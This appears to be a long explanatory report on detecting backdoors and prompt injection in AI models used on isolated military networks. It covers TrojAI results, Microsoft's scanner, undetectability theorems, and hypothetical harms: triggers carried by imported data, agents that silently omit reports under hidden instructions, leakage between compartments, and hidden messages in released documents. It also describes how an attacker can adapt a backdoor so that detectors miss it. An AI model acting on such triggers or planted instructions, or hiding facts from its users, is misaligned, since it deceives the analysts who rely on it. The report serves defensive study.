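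Bias is the best documented hidden behaviour. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested three DeepSeek models and found that they repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. An evaluation in English alone would have missed most of the bias. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so a buyer has good reason to expect some of this bias and to test for it.

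DeepSeek's models also had weak security in the 2025 tests. Agents built on its most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent. These defects are serious in a military system, but a company can produce them just by putting less effort into safety.

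They are not typical of every Chinese model either. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered what was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on it. It resisted newly developed attacks for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as closed American models.

The hardest case to classify comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks, with and without irrelevant details about who the code was for. Without such details, 19 percent of the programs had serious security flaws. When CrowdStrike said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 percent did. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned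 in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

This resembles a backdoor, since an ordinary word makes the model write worse code, but the effect is much smaller than in a deliberate attack. With 250 programs for each combination of details, the Tibet figure amounts to about 20 more flawed programs than usual. CrowdStrike also tried 120 combinations besides the baseline, and with so many comparisons some large differences will arise by chance. It thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training on political rules taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association affected the code it wrote.

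That explanation is plausible but unproved, and the model's behaviour alone can't show what the developer intended. The owner of a Tibetan control system has the same flawed program whichever explanation is right. But a buyer deciding whether to trust the company's next model needs to know, because the company may be willing to fix careless training.

These biases can also pass into models from other countries. DeepSeek made a smaller model by training an American open-weight model on R1's answers, and CrowdStrike found that it often showed even stronger biases than R1. A buyer who asks only where the original weights came from would miss this.

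The official evaluations of these Chinese models report no planted backdoors, but they also describe no tests designed to find one, so they do not show whether the models contain backdoors. The GLM-5.2 assessment measures general ability, hacking skill, resistance to hijacking and safeguards against misuse. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking.

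A foreign developer may face pressure from a government that the buyer regards as an adversary, and the buyer has little legal power over the developer. This is a good reason to be stricter with foreign models on a military network. Domestic models still need careful scrutiny, because they also learn from the public web and depend on the honesty of people with access to their training.

### What a signature proves about a model

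A careful buyer will check the supplier's signature on any model, as on any software update. The supplier signs a checksum, a short number calculated from the model's weights that changes if any weight changes. The buyer recalculates the checksum on the isolated network and compares it with the signed one.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking signed checksums, which is a good defence against replaced weights. In the two-dot version of the sorter, the supplier might sign a file in which the second weight is 0.8. If a courier changes that weight to 0.2 on the way, the file's checksum will no longer match the signed one, and the buyer will reject the file.

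Now suppose that someone altered the training images months earlier, so that training itself produced 0.2. The supplier has never had a file with 0.8 in it, so it signs the file with 0.2 in good faith. When the buyer checks the file, the checksums match and the signature is valid, because nobody has changed the poisoned file since the supplier signed it.

Developers can reduce this blind spot by signing each saved copy of the model during training and recording which data went into each stage. Swapping the weights between two stages would then leave a mismatch. Poisoned text from a public website would still pass, because its record would correctly show its source and that nobody had changed it afterwards. Finding that kind of tampering requires examining what the model learned from the text.

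## Testing a delivered model for hidden behaviour

Signatures, malware scanners and accuracy tests can all miss a backdoor, so a buyer needs tests designed to find one. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats behaviour hidden in the weights as a separate problem from malware in a model's files, and a subtler one.

From 2020, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, hired teams through a programme called TrojAI to build tests for that problem. The teams and the programme's testers published their results in January 2026.

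### How TrojAI worked

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes a buyer who receives a finished model from another company and can't see how that company trained it. The report's term for a backdoor is "trojan".

Testers from NIST and several other institutions trained 19,264 models for the programme and put backdoors in about half of them. In each round they gave the research teams some models labelled clean or backdoored, and kept others hidden. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package. NIST ran the package on the hidden models, on machines cut off from the internet, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Nobody on the team could examine the hidden models, so the detector had to work without human help. Teams could resubmit about twice a day, which allowed them to tune a detector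 to the hidden models by trial and error. NIST kept another set of models in reserve to check for this.

The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered programs that analyse text, programs that locate objects in pictures, malware detectors, and game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Large language models came last, in 2024, and the biggest had 9 billion parameters. To encourage methods that would work more generally, the testers gave teams fewer labeled models to learn from over time, going from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in the first round on large language models.

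Each detector returned a probability that a model had a backdoor. The first scoring rule punished confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent much of their time adjusting the probabilities. The programme then switched to a measure called AUC:

AUC = chance that a random backdoored model gets a higher score than a random clean one

A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every backdoored model above every clean one has an AUC of 1.0. AUC measures only the ranking, so a buyer still has to decide how high a score should be to flag a model.

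### Weight analysis

The teams developed two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces that a backdoor leaves in the weights:

1. The tester collects many models of the same kind, some clean and some backdoored.
2. For each layer of each model, the tester calculates summary figures, such as the largest weight, the average, the spread, and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input.
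3. The tester trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart from these figures.
4. The tester calculates the same figures for the suspect model, and the classifier gives it a score.

The tester never has to run the suspect model, so this is usually fast.

A tester can do one version by hand. In the last layer of an image classifier, each category has its own row of weights. If a trigger can send any picture to one category, a much wider range of features has to count towards that category than towards the others, and positive weights tend to pile up in its row. Suppose the weights in nine of the ten rows in the air force's sorter added up to between 40 and 45 each, while the row for "nothing of interest" added up to 90. That wouldn't prove there was a backdoor, but it would be a reason to examine that category first.

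Comparing weights is harder when the developers trained each model from scratch, because two networks can do the same job with their internal units in a different order. To get around this, one team sorted the weights by size before comparing them, which raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on a set of classifiers for handwritten digits. But sorting discards each weight's position, and on some models tuned from a common starting point it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

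Testing is much easier when models share a starting point, because the tester can subtract the original weights and study only what changed. A department can do this with an adapted version of a well-known open-weight model if it trusts the original, but not with a frontier model that a company trained from scratch. For a frontier model, the department is also unlikely to have dozens of clean and backdoored models of the same kind for step 1.

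Detection also got worse as the models got bigger, with the data and the trigger held constant. A large network has many weights it doesn't need, so a backdoor can consist of tiny changes to many of them. Reese and colleagues conclude that in large, complex models the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from the output. The tester picks an output that an attacker might want and searches for a small change to the input that produces it every time. Neural Cleanse, an early defence for image classifiers, did this with a pattern p and a mask m:

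altered picture = (1 − m) × original picture + m × p

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every dot. Where it is 0 the original dot stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. The tester takes a set of clean pictures and looks for the m and p that minimise

average error(model's answer to the altered picture, target output) + λ × total of m

The first term is small when the altered pictures all produce the target output. The second is small when the change covers few dots, and λ sets how much this second term counts. The search uses the same arithmetic as training, but it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the mask and pattern in small steps.

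The tester repeats the search with each possible output as the target and compares how much of the picture has to change. Suppose that forcing a picture into "aircraft" or "military vehicles" means changing about 30 percent of the pixels, but a patch covering 1 percent sends any picture to "nothing of interest". The model then probably has a backdoor. The patch is better evidence than an odd statistic in the weights, because the tester can put it on new pictures and see whether the answers change.

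The search can take a lot of computing. Some existing tools needed an average of 50 hours to check each of the object detectors, when the limit was 10 minutes. A team led by Purdue University cut the time to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising categories and parts of the picture.

Text is harder to search because words can't be changed in small steps. The Purdue team handled this by letting each position in the trigger hold a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, then gradually forcing the mixture towards a single word. For large language models, the team's tool, BAIT, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It tries each token as the start of an answer and checks whether the model continues with one fixed sequence unusually often. This works only if the backdoor always produces the same text.

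### Detection scores by round

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in their chapters on detection. A dash means they list none.

| Round | What the models did | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classified images | – | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Classified images | – | 0.93 |
| September 2021 | Answered questions about a text | – | 0.92 |
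| August 2022 | Located objects in images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classified images | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| December 2022 | Detected malicious PDF files | 0.99 | – |
| February 2023 | Located objects in images | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Played a simple game | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Answered questions about a text | 0.97 | – |
| November 2023 | Detected malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
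| February 2024 | Detected malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | – | 1.00 |

The report lists the game-playing result under trigger inversion, although the detector never reconstructed a trigger. The detector measured how much each part of the scene influenced the agent's choices, and found that a backdoored agent had no aversion to walking into lava.

Most scores are high, but they did not carry over well to new conditions. The two object-detection rounds set the same task, but the second used more types of model and more varied data. The weight-analysis method that scored 0.96 in the first round scored 0.52 in the second, barely better than guessing. Another weight-analysis method scored 0.75, while trigger inversion fell only from 0.96 to 0.93. Neither method did well on network traffic. Teams also had to do significant work to adapt a detector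 from one kind of AI to another, so a good record on image classifiers is weak evidence that a method will work on a language model.

The perfect score on large language models looks like the most relevant result for the systems now on classified networks, but that round had only 12 hidden models. If half of them had backdoors, as in the programme as a whole, a detector that misses one backdoor in three would still catch all six about 9 percent of the time:

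(2/3)⁶ = 0.088

According to the Purdue team, the backdoors were also an easy kind, with one random sentence as the trigger and another as the output.

That may explain why the same report calls large language models a "security crisis" and traditional detection methods obsolete. The report mainly concerns triggers that are abstract ideas or the course of a conversation, so there is no particular string of words to search for. "Obsolete" is too strong for backdoors with a fixed output, at least in models of this size.

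### Natural trojans

Some models have weaknesses that look like backdoors although nobody planted them. A model trained mostly on pictures of cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. The report calls such shortcuts "natural trojans". If nearly all the missile launchers in the air force's training pictures stood on sand, the sorter might label a launcher parked on snow "nothing of interest", and the snow would work much like a trigger.

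Natural trojans caused many false alarms in TrojAI because trigger inversion finds any small change that forces an output, whether or not someone planted it. In some clean object detectors, a suitable patch could force a wrong answer more than half the time. Many of the triggers that the Purdue team recovered from backdoored models had similar success rates, often 50 to 70 percent.

One of Purdue's tools, Ex-Ray, is designed to tell them apart by checking whether the trigger only imitates a real difference between two categories. If a face classifier distinguishes Alex from Brian mainly by the nose, pasting Brian's nose onto Alex can be expected to fool it. A patch unrelated to either face is more suspicious. Adding Ex-Ray to an existing scanner improved its overall accuracy by 17 to 41 percent.

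A flagged model may be unfit for use even if it has no planted backdoor, because an enemy who discovers its problem with snow can exploit it without tampering with the supply chain.

### Why removal remains unsolved

A buyer who finds a backdoor may want to repair the model, because a replacement can be expensive or unavailable. TrojAI added rounds for this in 2024 and scored the repairs with a measure called fidelity:

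fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

Suppose a repair cuts the success rate of the sorter's trigger from 96 to 24 percent and its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.9 to 90 percent. Its fidelity is

(96 − 24) ÷ 96 × (90 ÷ 95.9) = 0.70

On image classifiers, deleting suspicious weights scored 0.52. A method from the research institute SRI scored at least 0.94. It compared the model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, and corrected the new activity where necessary. On large language models, the best entry scored only 0.52. Two of the seven entries left those models scoring about 25 percent on a standard multiple-choice exam of general ability, the same as guessing among four options.

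Even a high score doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. The testers could measure what remained because they knew the trigger, which a buyer usually doesn't know. Repairing a model that never had a backdoor also makes it worse.

Testing is difficult partly because recognising a trigger and acting on it may involve different parts of a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes an experiment on language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, in which a trigger made the model switch from English to French or German. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the model from switching.

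The *Sleeper Agents* experiment showed that standard safety training leaves a backdoor in place, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites later work in which a more specialised kind of training weakened backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. Nobody has shown that this works reliably on models as large as those now in military use, so a department that finds a backdoor should replace the model if it can.

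### Scanners for language models

The best-documented scanner of 2026 comes from Microsoft. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that language models memorise some of their training text, and that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does, and works in four steps:

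1. It gets the model to produce text with almost no prompt, in 510 different ways, so that some of the memorised examples come out.
2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in this text.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and scores its effect on the model.
4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers substantially.

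The score in step 3 is a weighted sum of three quantities, all of which tend to be lower for a real trigger:

score = a × (attention to the candidate) + b × (unpredictability of the answer) + c × (likelihood of the normal answer)

Attention is how strongly a model draws on one piece of text while processing another. A backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, so attention from the question's words to the trigger is low. The trigger also makes the model's output more predictable and its usual answer less likely.

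The scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88 percent) with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models trained to write insecure code when triggered. Part of a trigger was often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner didn't always have to find the exact trigger.

These models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the scanner would perform on a model with hundreds of billions. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flags 20 percent of clean models would still correctly clear all 13 about one time in 18.

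Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, Purdue's winning tool from TrojAI, on their own models. It caught between 43 and 92 percent of the backdoored ones, depending on the model family, which they write was lower than its developers had reported. They were comparing a rival tool with their own, but detection rates often drop when someone else chooses the test, and the same might happen with Microsoft's scanner.

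The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer can't use it on a model whose weights the supplier keeps secret. The Hacker News (2026) notes that it doesn't work on proprietary models, though the supplier of such a model could still run it. A customer who suspects the supplier would gain little from that.

Other tools give the tester clues about the trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produces phrases resembling the trigger. One model's backdoor responded to lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to requests for role-play as an archaic character. None of its phrases set off the backdoor, so an investigator would still have had to find the actual trigger.

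A backdoor may be easier to detect when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple detectors using the sleeper-agent models' internal activity could predict when a model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. But such a detector has to run whenever the model is in use, and it can't establish on delivery that a model has no backdoor.

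### What a flag or a pass means

Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a test catches 90 percent of these but also flags 5 percent of clean models. If a buyer tested 100,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is 90 ÷ 5,085, or about 1.8 percent. The chance that a model which passed has one is 10 ÷ 94,915, or about 1 in 9,500. A flagged model is about 18 times as likely to have a backdoor as an untested model, but nearly all flags are still false alarms because clean models are far more common.

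A flag therefore justifies investigating a model, but it is a poor basis for accusing the supplier. A second test with the same error rates would flag 81 of the 90 backdoored models and about 250 of the 4,995 clean ones, so a model that failed both would have a backdoor about 24 percent of the time. This assumes the two tests' errors are independent. If both react to the same natural trojan, the second adds much less evidence.

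The probability that a model has a backdoor before it is tested matters as much as the quality of the test, and nobody knows that probability. Reese and colleagues write that researchers have run TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories without finding a coordinated attack on widely deployed systems, and that hidden triggers have not yet appeared in real use. That suggests a low rate for models in general, but a model built for a classified network is a much more attractive target, so its risk may be higher. If the probability were 1 in 10, a flagged model would have a backdoor about 67 percent of the time, and a model that passed would still have about a 1 in 87 chance of having one.

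### When the attacker knows the test

The 90 percent in this example describes backdoors like the ones the test's developers tried. An attacker who knows the test can choose a different kind, and several assumptions may then fail:

- The backdoor leaves unusual statistics in the weights.
- The trigger is a small, fixed change to the input.
- The output is always the same.
- The model has memorised the poisoned examples, and will respond to part of the trigger.
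- Two different tests are unlikely to miss the same backdoor.

A TrojAI team at Indiana University built backdoors that common forms of trigger inversion failed to find, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could adapt to their scanner. In the worst case, a test flags backdoored models no more often than clean ones. The catch rate in the example then falls from 90 to 5 percent, and a model that passes has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being backdoored as it had before the test.

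TrojAI's scores are probably optimistic because its teams could study labeled examples of each round's backdoors before submitting a detector, whereas a real attacker can study the published detectors before delivering a model. After delivery, the defender has the advantage because the attacker can no longer change the file. A department that keeps copies of all the models it has installed can retest them when better methods appear.

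### The undetectability theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some models can contain a backdoor that the buyer cannot feasibly detect. They imagined a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, with which it can make a tiny change to any application so that the model approves it. They proved separate theorems for a bank that can only query the model and for one that can also inspect its weights.

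The theorem about queries applies to every kind of classifier. If one-way functions exist (calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse), the company can build in a backdoor such that no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

The theorem about weights gives the tester the complete model and the training data. For any efficient test,

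chance of flagging a backdoored model − chance of flagging a clean model ≈ 0

The difference shrinks so fast as the problem grows that no realistic amount of computing can exploit it. This theorem has much narrower assumptions. The model must have a single hidden layer, whose weights the developer draws at random and never trains, and the attacker must control that draw. The theorem also assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are too hard for any efficient program, as does much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for another kind of single-layer network, under a different assumption.

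Neither theorem implies that testing a military language model is pointless. Such a model has many layers, and training changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result about weights a proof of concept, and leave open whether a backdoor of that kind would survive further training. Their theorem about queries covers large classifiers, but they do not try to hide the added mechanism from someone who can read the weights, so a department has good reason to insist on access to them.

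The theorems also show only that a skilled attacker could build an undetectable backdoor, and the paper suggests that planting one through poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces. A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Adding random noise to each input can stop the attacker's small change from triggering the backdoor, provided the defender can estimate the size of that change well.

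*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples, a defender with the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can learn which inputs trigger it. The model has to learn the trigger rule from the poisoned examples, and the defender can repeat that process. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it was also too hard for the model, and the attack fails. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters found no exception.

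To use Kaneko's result, the defender must already have examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, so it does not help to find a backdoor that nobody has noticed. It would be useful after an incident, when a department has collected enough of those inputs and wants to know what else would trigger the backdoor.

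## What a compromised model can do on a network with no internet

A backdoor that gets past the tests can do harm without further contact with the person who planted it. Ordinary malware usually needs a link to its maker to receive commands or deliver what it has stolen, but a backdoored model already has its instructions in its weights. The network's owners supply the trigger when they import data, and the model can then do harm by giving a plausible but wrong answer that an officer or another program acts on.

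No such attack on a classified network is publicly documented, so any account of its effects is hypothetical and rests on laboratory experiments. The lack of a known case is less reassuring than it would be for a worm. The worm Agent.btz copied itself onto drives and sent out a beacon that an analyst noticed. A compromised model might leave only a few wrong answers as evidence, and these could be mistaken for the ordinary errors of a sound model.

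### Activation through imported data

The Intellipedia analysts thought a saboteur would struggle to time an attack on an isolated network, because nobody outside could send the signal to start it. A compromised model that processes imported material makes this much easier, because the material can carry the signal. Isolated military networks take in satellite pictures, press reports and foreign documents, and an adversary writes some of that text and owns much of what the satellites photograph.

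Suppose an air force installs a backdoored version of the image sorter in January. In June the adversary makes a visible change to its missile launchers that matches the backdoor's trigger, and a commercial satellite photographs the launchers. The pictures are genuine, so the gateway finds nothing wrong when it checks their format and scans them for malware. The sorter then puts them in "nothing of interest".

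Isolation still makes data theft difficult. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) showed in a laboratory that a model's weights alone can make it secretly send data out of the computer it runs on. That attack needs a path to the public internet, so a true air gap blocks it.

### Blind spots in analysis

In their FAI commentary on secret loyalties, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest two hypothetical ways a hidden objective could affect military work. A model with a secret loyalty could be "blind" to intelligence that incriminates the actor it favours, and a backdoor might make an AI agent refuse to carry out a strike.

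A refusal would be easier to deal with than a blind spot, because the officer would notice it at once and could switch to another tool. With a blind spot, the officer would only see a shorter report. If a model summarises 40 reports about a harbour and leaves out the two that mention an unusual shipment, every sentence in the summary can still be true, and an analyst who checks the references will find them correct. Stuxnet's false readings also hid a problem, but only at one plant, whereas many offices may rely on the same model.

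### Flawed code written inside the network

The Pentagon's official procedures for developing software with AI took effect on 8 September 2026, according to Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026). If a model that writes code on a secret network had a backdoor like the one in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, it could add security flaws to the network's own programs. Inspectors at the gateway would never see this code, because it would never cross the air gap. The programs the model had written would also stay in service after the model was replaced.

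On an isolated network, only an insider or malware that came in by another route can exploit a security flaw. The attacker would gain more from a program that failed at a bad moment, or from one that staff later copied to a connected system.

Reviewers might find a planted flaw without suspecting the model, because the flaw could easily pass for an accidental mistake. In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 made serious mistakes even in response to ordinary requests.

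### Misuse of an agent's permissions

A compromised model that only answers questions can mislead people, but a compromised agent can also act, using whatever permissions its owner has given it, without having to steal a password. For example, it can corrupt a database it is allowed to edit, or forward a file to the wrong person if it can send internal messages.

Organisations generally restrict these permissions, according to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Systems that analyse intelligence see only part of the data, and systems that support planning cannot carry out the plans. But *Off Target* predicts growing pressure to relax these limits, because a good analysis system is more valuable when it can read more data, and a good planning system is more valuable when it is connected to command systems. The paper quotes the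 AI strategy of January 2026, in which the Pentagon accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

It is hard to tell how much agents can already do on military networks. In September 2026 an official told Vincent that users of GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform, could not build agents or connect the system to their e-mail. But a photograph published with Vincent's article shows the platform's task force training sailors to build agents in July 2026. There is even less public information about agents on the classified networks.

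### Prompt injection through collected documents

An attacker can also misdirect a model that has no backdoor by hiding instructions in material the model reads, a technique called prompt injection. It works because the model receives its standing instructions, the user's request and the documents as one long text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to follow.

Military intelligence is especially exposed to instructions hidden in documents, since analysts collect many documents because an adversary wrote them. In a hypothetical case, an agent summarises 300 foreign files, and a passage in one of them tells AI systems to leave out a certain ship. The passage would look like ordinary prose to a guard at the gateway. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with the supply chain and can send new instructions in new documents. However, anyone who reads the passage may notice the instruction,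 which isn't true of a backdoor in the weights.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts over three weeks to hijack agents built on 13 models. The agents used software tools, wrote code, or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and did not reveal this in its final answer.

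In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent e-mails. Text hidden in a marketing e-mail made the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The user saw a normal answer, as would an analyst whose model had skipped a report.

About 3.2 percent of the attempts succeeded (8,648 in all). The rate was 0.5 percent for the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 8.5 percent for the least resistant, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents using tools (4.8 percent) than against those operating a screen (3.1 percent) or writing code (2.5 percent).

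The attackers could read the conversation so far, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could watch the result and try again, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. An outsider attacking an air-gapped network has none of these advantages but can practise on other models. This would probably help, because the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition also worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. An attacker who does not know which model a network uses could practise on the available model that is hardest to beat.

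Those models are now old. Anthropic has published results for several newer ones, which VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6 and The Decoder for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5:

| Model | Test conditions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
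| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |

A single rate for a model means little, because the same model scored 0 percent in one setting and 57.1 percent in another. The newer models do seem much harder to hijack, and Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the external benchmark.

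These scores may make the models look safer than they are. According to TechFeed, the benchmark uses 1,130 existing attacks in 28 scenarios, and Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt have beaten defences that once had a 0 percent attack success rate. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's recent Gemini 4 Carbon. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection of attacks may just repeat the same one.

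Another problem for the US military is that the best of these figures are for Claude models, which the Pentagon has been removing from its classified systems.

Even a low rate can matter if an agent reads a lot of hostile text. If each planted document had a 0.5 percent chance of working, independently of the others, and 200 of them reached the agent, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 63 percent

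The real figure could be much lower, because documents that use the same trick tend to fail together. It could also be higher, because the 0.5 percent includes all of the competitors' failed experiments, while a spy service would send only attacks that had worked in testing.

### Leakage between compartments

Intelligence agencies divide their secrets into compartments and give each person access only to what the job requires, so people on a classified network aren't allowed to read everything on it. An air gap doesn't enforce these divisions, because everyone involved is already on the network.

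*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst. An analyst who works on Iraq should not be reading reports from secret sources in Asia. If one assistant had learned everything the agency knows, that analyst could ask it for the sources' real names.

The usual remedy is to keep secrets out of the model and in separate document libraries:

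1. The Iraq analyst types a question.
2. The system searches only the library that the analyst has clearance to use.
3. It gives the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write an answer.
4. When the session ends, the system deletes the question and the answer.

Raymond now runs a company that helps build such systems, so he has an interest in recommending them, but his reasoning is sound. A model cannot disclose a document it never received, even if it has a backdoor, as long as ordinary software outside the model checks the analyst's clearance. The libraries do less to protect integrity, because a compromised model can still distort the passages it receives.

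The protection weakens when one assistant serves people with different clearances or reads several libraries at once. The model then has to withhold some of what it has been given, depending on who is asking. CNAS notes that developers have mostly trained models to be helpful and honest, and that behaviour that depends on a user's authorisation is much harder to train. A sound model might reveal a secret by mistake, while a compromised one might, hypothetically, copy it into a shared summary whenever a certain subject came up.

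### Training on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, according to The Decoder, models on classified systems could process such data but could not be trained on it. The Pentagon planned to start by testing models trained on unclassified data.

Training would take place in a data centre approved for classified work, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. The Pentagon would remain the only owner of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. These reports describe a plan and do not show that any such training had begun.

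Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that staff across the department might use the same model and learn secrets they are not cleared to know. Mehta did not expect the secrets to become public, because the military would keep these models to itself.

Keeping documents in separate libraries can't prevent a model from revealing what it learned from them to people without the right clearance. Software can check a person's clearance before it opens a document, but what a model learned from that document is spread across weights that every user shares. Deleting the document afterwards doesn't remove that information from the weights. The safest arrangement would be to restrict each model to people cleared for everything in its training data, but this would require many models or leave very few users.

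How much a model trained on military secrets would reveal is uncertain, and there is no public figure for it. Language models memorise some of their training text, and Microsoft's backdoor scanner depends on this. German writes that the right prompt could bring out the contents of any confidential file used in training. That probably overstates the danger, because models remember some passages better than others, and the article gives no measurements.

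Haryati and Zychlinski cite 2024 research showing that an attacker can alter a pretrained model to steal the data a later user trains it on. On an isolated network, the attacker would still need someone to query the model or carry its weights out. Classified training data may also include documents written by an adversary, so poisoned text could affect the weights even if the original supplier did nothing wrong.

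### Released documents and the classification pilot

Militaries also release information from isolated networks on purpose, such as reports for allies and declassified records. A compromised model that helps write these could, hypothetically, include a detail that should have stayed on the network, or hide a short message in its choice of words. The attacker would need only a copy of the released document, not a network connection. Hidden messages would probably carry very little information, whereas a wrong decision about whether a document is secret could release all of it.

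For this reason, the use of AI in classification deserves attention. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a memorandum that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued on 5 October. It orders a small-scale trial, within six months, of an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported the rollout on 24 November. There is no evidence that anyone has tampered with ACME.

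If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. An original decision is an official's first ruling that information needs protection, and people who later use the information copy that ruling into their own documents. A mistake in the reference could spread to many documents. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models the trial would use.

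The existing process is poor. Hundreds of officials make these decisions with outdated tools, and an Air Force notice to industry cited high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. ACME should be compared with this process, and an uncompromised system could be an improvement even if it makes mistakes.

Josh Wallin, a researcher at CNAS, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce misclassification and that most information is not especially sensitive. But Wallin warned that mistakes could happen faster. Sensitive material might reach allies with weaker security, and an adversary could combine several harmless-looking releases to work out a secret.

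If the department used AI to review the entire backlog and the AI wrongly released 0.1 percent of it, the 140,000 released pages would be scattered over every subject, and most might be of little use to a spy. A compromised model could do more damage with far fewer mistakes. If it wrongly released 140 pages about one weapon, its error rate would rise by one in a million, and an audit of average accuracy would miss the change. The model could also classify material too highly, so that a warning reached allies late or not at all.

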